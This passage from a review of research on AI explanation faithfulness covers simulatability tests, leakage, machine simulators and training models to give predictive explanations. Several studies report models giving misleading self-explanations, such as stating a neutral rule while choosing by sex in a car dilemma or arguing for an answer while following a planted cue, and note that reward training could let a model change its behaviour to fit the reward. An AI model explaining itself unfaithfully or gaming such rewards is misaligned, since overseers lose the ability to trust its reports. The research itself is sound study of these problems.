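Participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One participant used an explanation to predict the model's answer to a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. The explanation described a national programme of free or cheap school lunches for eligible pupils. Other changed questions were so close to the original that people predicted the same answer without help. Sometimes the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. In another case, a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs misled a participant into inferring that the model would call police work dangerous. The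 researchers give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

Explanations helped the language-model judges much more than they helped people. A weaker judge improved by an average of about 30 percentage points (30.2 with chains of thought and 31.5 with post-hoc explanations), and a stronger one by about 15 (14.9 and 15.6). The stronger judge could already predict more without help, so it had less room to improve. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The judges could also give no prediction, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the judges' gains are weak evidence that people would benefit as much.

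Judges also tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations from GPT-4 usually weakened this tendency, especially where the original answer was wrong. Judges then repeated it 20 to 30 points less often on questions written by language models, but mostly less than 10 points less often on the controlled edits. This drop doesn't show by itself that the judges were predicting better, although the researchers see it as a useful correction. Repeating the original answer is a mistake only if the model changes its answer, and a model that was wrong about one question may well be wrong about a similar one.

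### Attributions and rationales compared

Explanations that help a judge may do so by revealing how the model works or by helping the judge do the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* provides a way to separate the two. Three fairly small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The "changed input" was a different question, not an edited version of the first one.

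The researchers compared the models' own written rationales with feature attributions put into words. To find the attributions, they altered parts of the passage and measured how much the answer changed. They then inserted the most influential sentence or tokens (words or parts of words) into a fixed template.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points (range over three models) |
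| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Sentence plus tokens | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential tokens | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording didn't make explanations more useful for predicting a model's answer to a changed input. A single sentence from the passage was more useful than a post-hoc rationale. Chains of thought did best across 1,204 pairs of questions, although Chen and colleagues had found them no better than post-hoc explanations.

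The likely reason is that these chains of thought contain a lot of information about the passage. When the judge used Llama 3's chains of thought to predict the *other* models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3's own answers, so only about 6 points depend on whose reasoning it was. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage was about an Office of Western Medicine and never mentioned an Eastern one. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.

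### Choosing the changed inputs

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which changed questions the language model writes. This is the main weakness of counterfactual tests, because the same explanation can pass with one set of questions and fail with another. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies for using edits that are too small, are irrelevant or incoherent, or test outside knowledge.

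Most earlier studies changed one concept at a time, which can make a vague explanation look as good as an exact one. The toy loan model, whose passing score is 20, refused an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15. If the debt falls only to 14, the model still refuses, and a reader can predict this by repeating the original answer. If the debt rises instead, a reader who knows only that debt counts against applicants will also predict correctly. But if the income rises to 60 and the debt rises too, the model approves with a debt of 19 (a score of 22) and refuses with a debt of 21 (a score of 18). Only a reader who knows the formula and the passing score can tell these two cases apart.

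Incoherent edits can make a good explanation look bad. Some researchers have inserted random words into the input or let a language model rewrite it freely. When Mayne and colleagues applied one earlier method to breast cancer data, it produced patient records that were medically inconsistent. A model may not apply the same rule to an impossible patient as to a real one, so a reader who uses an accurate explanation can still predict the wrong output. If the edit is merely irrelevant, the output will probably stay the same, and the explanation has little chance to help.

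The third fault appears in an example that Chen and colleagues gave their question-writing model to imitate. A model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. It answers "no", because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The changed question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the reader is supposed to predict "yes".

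But the explanation contains nothing about dollar bills. If the model's figure for a bill's weight is 3 grams, it will answer "no" while comparing weights exactly as it did before, and the test will score the explanation as wrong. In Hempel's terms, the explanation supplies the law but not the particular conditions of the new case. A correct prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends partly on the reader and the model having the same information about money.

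Chen and colleagues knew about this problem. They told readers to fill gaps in the explanation with ordinary human knowledge, because checking the model's background assumptions for every new question would take too long. This is reasonable when almost everyone agrees on the missing fact, such as that pork belly is pork, but it works less well when people are less likely to agree, as with the weight of a dollar bill.

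Mayne and colleagues take their changed inputs from real records, such as those of heart patients, instead of inventing edits. For each record, they find others in the same dataset that differ in at most two features, and they include a mix of correct answers. This keeps the changed inputs realistic and close to the original, but the result still depends on how many differences they allow. In an experiment with one model, the benefit of its explanations shrank as the limit rose from two features to three and then five.

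A test that uses only real records may also fail to distinguish a cause from a sign. Suppose the applicants with heavy debts are nearly always tenants, and someone explains the loan model by saying that it refuses tenants. The explanation is false, since the model doesn't use housing at all, but it will predict most refusals correctly. To expose the error, we need tenants without debts or homeowners with heavy debts, and the dataset may contain hardly any. The barometer example had the same problem, and it took an artificial setting, a sealed chamber, to separate the barometer's reading from the storm.

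Hase and Potts instead have a language model write the questions, and keep only those on which the simulator and the model being explained disagree about the right answer. The simulator then can't succeed by giving its own answer, so it has to rely on the explanation. This removes much of the credit for knowledge the two share, but the score covers only questions on which that particular simulator disagrees with the model, and these would differ for another simulator.

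Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use experiments to find edits that matter. In one case, they asked the language model Gemma 3 to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, and renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. Renaming doesn't change what the code does, so this edit tests the proposed cause directly, much as holding a barometer's needle still would test whether the needle causes storms.

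From many such experiments, the researchers built a test in which a predictor judges whether an edit will change a model's behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers also exclude edits that alter several things at once and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. These rules make the answers clear but favour behaviour with one dominant cause. If two factors each shift the frequency by 30 points, the test excludes both edits.

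An explanation method can seem useful or useless depending on which behaviour is being predicted. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. None of them helped the predictor, although similar tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide a particular quirk. In those studies, the quirk often showed up as a concept that was absent from the prompt, so it stood out. In natural cases like the script, the cause is already in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know that it affects the output. For one of the tools, the researchers found an explicit statement of that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

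## Machine simulators in place of people

Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, and small ones such as Hase and Bansal's give uncertain results. A language model can cheaply make the same kind of prediction thousands of times. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared ways of explaining text classifiers, running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator for about $7. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) add that developers can't tune an explanation method automatically if every adjustment needs a new round of participants, and that people could never check an explanation of every neuron in a large network.

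A machine simulator gets the same material as a human participant and must predict the same outputs. Some researchers train a model for this task, while others prompt a general language model. Both approaches have the same problems as the human tests, because the simulator may get the answer directly from the explanation or be able to predict the output without it.

### Adjusting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with both problems in one score. Their simulator was T5, a language model that is small by current standards. They trained it to predict another model's answers from questions and explanations, and randomly removed one or the other during training so that it learned to use both. Afterwards T5 made three predictions for each example: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation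 alone. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, the researchers counted it as leaking. They then calculated:

```
gain in a group  =  accuracy with question and explanation
                    - accuracy with question alone

adjusted score   =  (gain in leaking group
                     + gain in non-leaking group) / 2
```

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, the simulator gets 48 answers right from the questions alone and 76 with the explanations, a gain of 35 percentage points. Among the other 20, it gets 12 right from the questions alone and 11 with the explanations, a loss of 5 points. The plain simulatability gain is 27 points, mostly because so many explanations leak. The adjusted score, which weights both groups equally, is 15 points.

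The adjustment mattered for one model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. T5 predicted 93.7% of the model's answers when given its explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to make T5's predictions less accurate. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 on the same task and 14.7 on common-sense questions, similar to the best model's 6.7 and 10.3.

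Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that 85% of the human explanations leaked on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task. Asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, a model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This explanation reveals the answer while also giving a reason for it. The adjustment for leakage is only partial, because an explanation that merely repeats the output still earns credit in the leaking group whenever the simulator would have been wrong without it.

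A cleaner solution is to withhold explanations during the test, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test with people. Danish Pruthi and colleagues applied this to machines by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The student saw explanations of the teacher's outputs during training but not during the test, so the explanations could help only if the student learned something from them that applied to new inputs.

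### Screening methods with machines

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues use tests called SimEvals to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. For each kind of explanation, they train a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, on the material a participant would see. The agent's accuracy on new cases shows how much usable information that material contains.

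The *ALMANACS* benchmark uses GPT-4 as the simulator and covers twelve topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Its yes/no questions have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 can't succeed by knowing the right one. GPT-4 sees ten similar questions, each with the probability that the model being explained would answer "yes", and then estimates that probability for a new question. The score measures how far the estimate is from the model's actual probability, so zero is perfect. Scoring probabilities suits models whose answers are partly random.

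Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation and found that none reliably helped GPT-4 predict the behavior of two small language models. Without explanations, GPT-4's average scores were 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. With them, the scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

GPT-4's limitations don't fully account for this result. The researchers also had it predict an artificial model that followed a simple formula with random weights. A vague description of the formula improved GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use an explanation that contained the information it needed, at least for a model this simple.

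The *ConSim* protocol, which tests concept-based explanations, has three phases. The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. It then studies examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, for which it gets no explanations. When the simulator saw the real class names, such as "surgeon", the explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". The explanations then clearly helped.

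### A positive result for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues use machine simulators in their counterfactual test on real records. A language model answers a question about one record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A simulator receives the record and the answer and predicts the model's answer for a second, similar record, first without the explanation and then with it.

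Because a simulator that starts out more accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

```
                     accuracy with - accuracy without
normalized gain  =  ----------------------------------
                          1 - accuracy without
```

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A rise from 0.50 to 0.65 also gives 0.30. In both cases the number of errors falls by 30%, though the explanations may correct more errors than that and introduce new ones.

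The study covered 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets involved predictions about people, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon quit. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five other models or members of the same families served as simulators. Every model's explanations helped on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalization. The table shows five of the models.

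| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Cases where all five simulators were wrong with the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

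Newer models have since replaced the leading systems in this test, and the figures may not hold for them. Size does not reliably predict a model's score. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models tested, scored highest.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers on different attempts can't be predicted perfectly. By sampling repeated answers, the researchers estimated that the highest possible normalized gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both models, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

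The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. Across all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means simulators did better without its explanations.

For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more useful than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by contrast, chains of thought helped most, probably because they repeated useful facts from the passage. In the Qwen tests, the simulator already had the whole second record, so it needed the model's criteria more than extra facts.

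### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation can help a simulator without describing how the model reached its answer. It might contain sensible medical or economic reasoning that most models would follow. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by another model, from a different family, that had given the same answer.

Self-explanations did slightly better in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided roughly 90% of the gain that self-explanations did.

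One case shows where the difference came from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the second record, she had a higher degree and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

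Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the same tendencies may shape both the answer and the explanation. A model that tends to associate short tenure with quitting will probably mention tenure when it justifies a prediction, even if it can't observe its own reasoning. The explanation would be equally useful to a simulator in either case.

The borrowed explanations came from models that had given the same answer, so some may also have succeeded because they were true of the model they were supposed to explain. Two loan officers who both refuse an applicant because of her debts, for example, can each explain the other's decision accurately. The comparison therefore gives a conservative estimate of how much the simulators learned about one particular model.

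Explanations helped partly by correcting the simulators' tendency to predict that a changed record would change the model's answer. Without explanations, the simulators predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the simulator. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Any plausible list of reasons might have this effect by making the original answer seem less likely to change, which would help to explain why borrowed explanations did so well.

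The gain also depended on the simulator's ability. The three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5, although the stronger ones made predictions for fewer pairs. Normalized gains calculated from the same figures still differ, at about a third for the weaker simulators and just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

### When every simulator is wrong

In 5% to 15% of cases, all five simulators predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading". In one example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can go straight on and hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The women have the same occupations as the men.

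GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight on. Claude explained that the car should not take active measures to harm people. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason, that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve.

In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men. The stated principle entails the original choice, so these explanations look like good D-N explanations. However, Hempel also required the laws in an explanation to be true, and neither model consistently followed the rule it gave. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part, but it is less likely to have produced the same reversal in two models than in one.

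Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual cause of such failures. On the income questions, explanations were most often highly misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference.

The phrase "highly misleading" may also overstate the problem, because the count includes every case in which all five simulators were wrong with the explanation, whether or not any of them were right without it. Some of these explanations may have just failed to correct a mistake that the simulators would have made anyway.

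### Simulators that do the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a much less encouraging result. They repeated the *ConSim* experiments with new simulators and also tested feature attributions and written rationales. The explained models classified texts by topic, emotion, the writer's opinion of a film, or the occupation of the person described.

Concept-based explanations usually raised accuracy by only one to three points for three of the four simulators. Feature attributions gave a significant gain for one simulator, and rationales didn't reliably help any of them. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, generally did worse with explanations.

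Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and pay little attention to the explanations. One piece of evidence comes from simulators that saw only the text and the class names, without any examples of the classifier's outputs. On several datasets they still scored above 0.7. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct label would score only 0.5. On a test of 20 texts, the arithmetic is:

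```
Texts the classifier got right                      10
Texts the classifier got wrong                      10

Matches needed for a score of 0.7                   14
Most that can come from the first group             10
Fewest that must come from its errors                4

4 / 10 = 40% of the classifier's errors
```

The simulators therefore shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs. This may happen when a text is ambiguous. For example, a surgeon's biography might mention clinics and patients but no operations, so both the classifier and the simulator take her for a physician. Balancing a test, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't remove the advantage a simulator gets from making the same mistakes as the model.

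On a dataset of film reviews, the simulators judged the reviews well but predicted the classifier's output badly. With only the task description and the class names, each gave the correct label more than 90% of the time. Their agreement with the classifier was only 45% to 53%, whatever else the prompt contained. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the two disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

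The quality of the explanations seemed to have little effect on the scores. One method described the concept behind the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against the class. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712, on the set of occupations that included dentists.

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering directly, but Poché and colleagues show that it creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It scored just 0.002 higher than no explanation when the real names were visible, but 0.138 higher when they were hidden, beating every genuine method. With the names hidden, the explanation revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", so the simulator could classify the texts itself again.

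This undermines *ConSim*'s strongest evidence that explanations help, which came from tests with hidden names. A genuine concept such as "operating theatre, scalpel" could help in the same way, by revealing which label means "surgeon". Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms would still reveal them.

Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only leaks, to test whether real methods beat it. They also recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. They acknowledge that larger models might behave differently from their simulators, which had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning.

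### How far the criticism reaches

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help machine simulators, but their tests are very different.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Poché and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they explained | Language models' answers about people's records and moral dilemmas | Outputs of text classifiers |
| Explanations | Written by the model itself | Concepts, attributions, and rationales written by other models |
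| What the simulator studied | One case and its answer | Usually 20 examples with outputs |
| What it predicted | The answer to a closely related case | The output on a separate text |
| Typical gain | 4 to 11 points | 1 to 3 points for concepts, less for the others |

Poché and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a simulator gives its own answer instead of predicting the model's. The simulator will do this with and without the explanation, so even a good explanation will barely improve its predictions. The shortcut therefore hides the value of good explanations, and can't by itself produce a positive result like that of Mayne and colleagues.

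It also could have less effect in the study by Mayne and colleagues, because the questions were hard. On the six datasets with known answers, even GPT-5.2 was right only about two-thirds of the time. A simulator's own opinion about whether an employee will quit, for example, is a poor guide to another model's opinion. The simulators were still 65% to 79% accurate without explanations, partly because they could see the model's answer to the first question.

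The leakage that affects hidden class names does not apply either. Mayne and colleagues used the real names and showed the simulator the model's original answer in both conditions, so the explanation could not reveal that answer. The model also wrote the explanation without access to the second record.

The criticism does apply to what the positive result means. An explanation can improve predictions by giving the simulator general information about the task, as a list of class names does in the *ConSim* tests. Borrowed explanations also produced much of the gain, so that part doesn't depend on the model's own account. The best evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model is therefore their advantage over borrowed ones, which was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain.

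This also helps explain the *ALMANACS* result. The shortcut is a less convincing reason for that result, because the questions had no correct answers and GPT-4 could use explanations of an artificial model. But the models tested were small, and GPT-4 had to predict their answers to new questions from ten earlier examples. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations by the smallest models helped least, and that the benefit shrank as the second case became less like the first.

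### What a machine's success shows about people

A machine simulator is closer than a person to Hempel's ideal reasoner. If the simulator predicts better when given an explanation, the explanation contains information that supports the prediction, at least for the machine. This doesn't show whether people can find that information too.

Three studies compared machines with people directly. The 2022 study of trained agents has the clearest results. Its forward test compared the agents with Hase and Bansal's students, and its other two tasks used 20 online workers per condition. In one of these tasks, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the other, they judged from a model's outputs and explanations whether its training data contained a particular error, in which an average had replaced some people's ages. GAM, one of the explanations, shows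 a separate effect for each feature.

| Task | Information given | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
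| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On the last two tasks, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most. But people did far worse than the agents, and small differences in the agents' results didn't show up in people's. On the second task, SHAP raised the agent's accuracy by about 5 points, while people who saw SHAP scores did slightly worse than people who saw no explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to estimate how well people will do.

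The forward test is weaker evidence. The agent saw an explanation of the record it had to predict, and LIME's scores add up to roughly the model's output, so the agent may have reached perfect accuracy just by adding them. The human figures match Hase and Bansal's results for tabular data, which combined forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward part, their students saw no explanations of the test records. The two rankings agree, but the agent and the students did different tasks.

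Hase and colleagues compared T5 with people on 600 individual examples, with three of the researchers acting as simulators. They agreed with T5 in 78% of cases about whether an explanation leaked, but less often about whether it helped. In 159 cases, T5 predicted correctly only with the explanation. The explanation made the same difference to the human simulator in only 50 of these and no difference in 104, often because the person could already tell the answer from the question. People were better than T5 at predicting people's answers, but T5 was better at predicting models' answers.

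For *ALMANACS*, ten people worked 40 hours each and made predictions for 1,848 of the prompts. As with GPT-4, no kind of explanation clearly helped overall. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost every topic, with or without explanations. On hiring decisions, however, rationales and one type of feature attribution helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to report a false one.

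That inference holds only when the machine fails to improve because it already predicts well. The opposite error occurs when a machine picks up information that people miss, as the agents did with LIME. This may also explain why self-explanations helped language-model judges much more than people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Mayne and colleagues used no human simulators, so their result supports the claim that self-explanations contain information that helps predict a model. It doesn't yet show that reading the same explanations would help a doctor or a loan officer predict the model.

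## Training models to give explanations that predict

Evaluating explanations with machine simulators takes few resources, so researchers can also use the results to train models. Hase and Potts did this in February 2026 with Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards a model for writing a chain of thought that lets a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

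### How the training works

The researchers prepare the pairs of questions once, then repeat the other four steps for up to six rounds.

1. **Pair the inputs.** The researchers insert a cue into a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The changed input is the same question without the cue. In a separate, general version of the training, a language model writes a related question instead.
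2. **Sample the reasoning.** The model reasons through and answers both questions. It answers the original once in cue training and 16 times in the general version.
3. **Get the simulator's verdict.** A simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the changed question. It also predicts without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. **Rewrite reasoning that failed.** If no sample led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator gets it right, giving up after ten attempts.
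5. **Train on the contrast.** Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Leaving out a small constant, the last step minimizes this loss:

```
loss = - R × log p(successful reasoning and answer)
       - 0.4 × R × log(1 - p(failed reasoning and answer))
```

Here p is the probability that the model writes the text. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction.

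One law question was about why a man who had started a fire in a restaurant was guilty of arson. The model chose A without a cue, but B when told that a professor favoured B. Before training, it gave a legal argument for B. After training, it gave an argument for A, then wrote that it would defer to the professor and answer B. The simulator could now predict that the model would choose A without the cue.

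### The G-mean

Every question has two options, so in the cue test the simulator only has to decide whether the cue changed the model's answer. Most cues don't, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, the geometric mean of two rates:

```
recall       =  share of changed answers that the simulator detects
specificity  =  share of unchanged answers that it calls unchanged
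G-mean       =  √(recall × specificity)
```

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with cues, and the cues change 200 of its answers (all figures invented).

| Simulator | Changed answers detected (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Accuracy | G-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "unchanged" | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Reads reasoning from before training | 50 | 40 | 81% | 49% |
| Reads reasoning from after training | 160 | 40 | 92% | 87% |

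After training, recall is 80% and specificity is 95%, so the G-mean is √(0.80 × 0.95), or 87%. The G-mean rose by 38 points, while accuracy rose by only 11.

### Why 35 points in one test and 2 in the other

Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by about 35 points on a broad exam and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model also improved on cues it had not seen in training. For another model, training raised the G-mean by 36 points, while a prompt describing the simulation test raised it by only 11.

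On the general changed questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Part of the difference between this and the 35-point gain comes from using different metrics. Hase and Potts call both figures accuracy points in their abstract, but the 35-point gain is in G-mean, which can rise several times as much as accuracy.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what the model learned. In cue training, the original question contains the cue that the test will remove, so the model can identify which part will change. When the researchers put the cue in the changed question instead, the model had to explain its behavior without being shown which cue would appear. Its explanation might cover a comment marking the correct answer when the changed question contained a professor's opinion. General changes are even harder to anticipate.

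Results for cues that argue *against* an answer also suggest that the skill is narrow. Hase and Potts trained a model on four of these cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It learned the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. They suspect that negation is the problem. They also found no transfer between the cue training and the general training. A model that had learned to report whatever its answers depend on should have done better in both respects. The trained model seems mainly to have learned to detect a suggested answer and report whether it followed the suggestion.

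The general training did sometimes produce better reasons. One question was whether a parent could justify not taking a son camping "because he knows how to swim". Before training, the model's explanation was only that knowing how to swim wouldn't prevent camping. After training, the explanation also included that camping doesn't require swimming, which let the simulator predict the model's answer for a boy who can't swim.

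### Explanations of unusual behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported training that used far more varied behaviour than reactions to planted cues. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and used an investigating model to find the causes of unexpected responses, such as Gemma's error about the script. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

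The researchers used these investigations to train models in two ways. In one, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. In the other, it learned to write a full explanation that included the causes, the experiments supporting them and the hypotheses the investigator had rejected. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 explanations from Claude Opus 4.6, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 34,000 from its own investigations.

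Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether edits would change the model's behaviour in new cases, with and without its explanation. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. A strong simulator can already predict well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation is more likely to make its predictions worse.

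The same training had mixed results when the researchers planted cues. A user stated an opinion on a moral dilemma, Qwen3-8B gave its verdict, and the researchers asked it why. Before training, it attributed 1% of its verdicts to the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion had mattered. After training, it did so far more often, but at nearly the same rate when the opinion had mattered (84%) as when it had not (82%).

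On those figures, the G-mean would have risen from 10% to 39%, while accuracy went from 50% to 51%. A large gain in G-mean can therefore reflect very little improvement unless false alarms stay low, as they did for Hase and Potts on the sentence task. The larger model did get better at attributing answers to cues, with its accuracy rising from 59% to 68% across two kinds of cue test.

Yes/no training worked more consistently. Both models improved on new behaviours and on planted cues, and on the new behaviours they roughly matched Opus 4.8. So they became better at predicting the effects of edits, but not reliably better at explaining their behaviour.

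The simulation test may understate what the explanations contain, because an explanation can be correct without addressing the edit used in the test. In cases with one clear trigger, trained models named that trigger more often. But Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, because the same process produced the training data and the test.

### When the test becomes the target

Once researchers train a model on simulatability, a higher score may mean that its explanations describe its process more accurately. But it may also mean that the explanations only indicate what the model will do, or that the model's behaviour has changed to fit them.

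Pres and colleagues showed that training either a model's stated rules for refusing requests or its responses can make the two match better. In both cases, they trained to raise a score for how well the responses followed the rules. Training the rules increased the normalized simulatability gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the responses cut failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. However, the normalized gain after this training was −0.29, because the stated rules were still too vague to help a simulator.

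Hase and Potts can largely rule out that their gains on cues came from changes in the model's behaviour. The simulator given only the answers did no better after training, and for large models the cues changed about as many answers as before. But they had to choose the weight R carefully. Reasoning can correct a wrong prediction mainly when a cue has changed the answer, so a larger weight can train the model to follow cues more often.

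They can't rule it out for the general questions, because on two of the four datasets the simulator improved just as it would if the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward with a similar risk. A model earns it by mentioning a factor if and only if that factor influenced its decision, and the method remeasures the influence at each training step. A model could therefore earn the reward by changing what influences it. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effects of the edits on the original models, so later changes in behaviour could not make a prediction correct.

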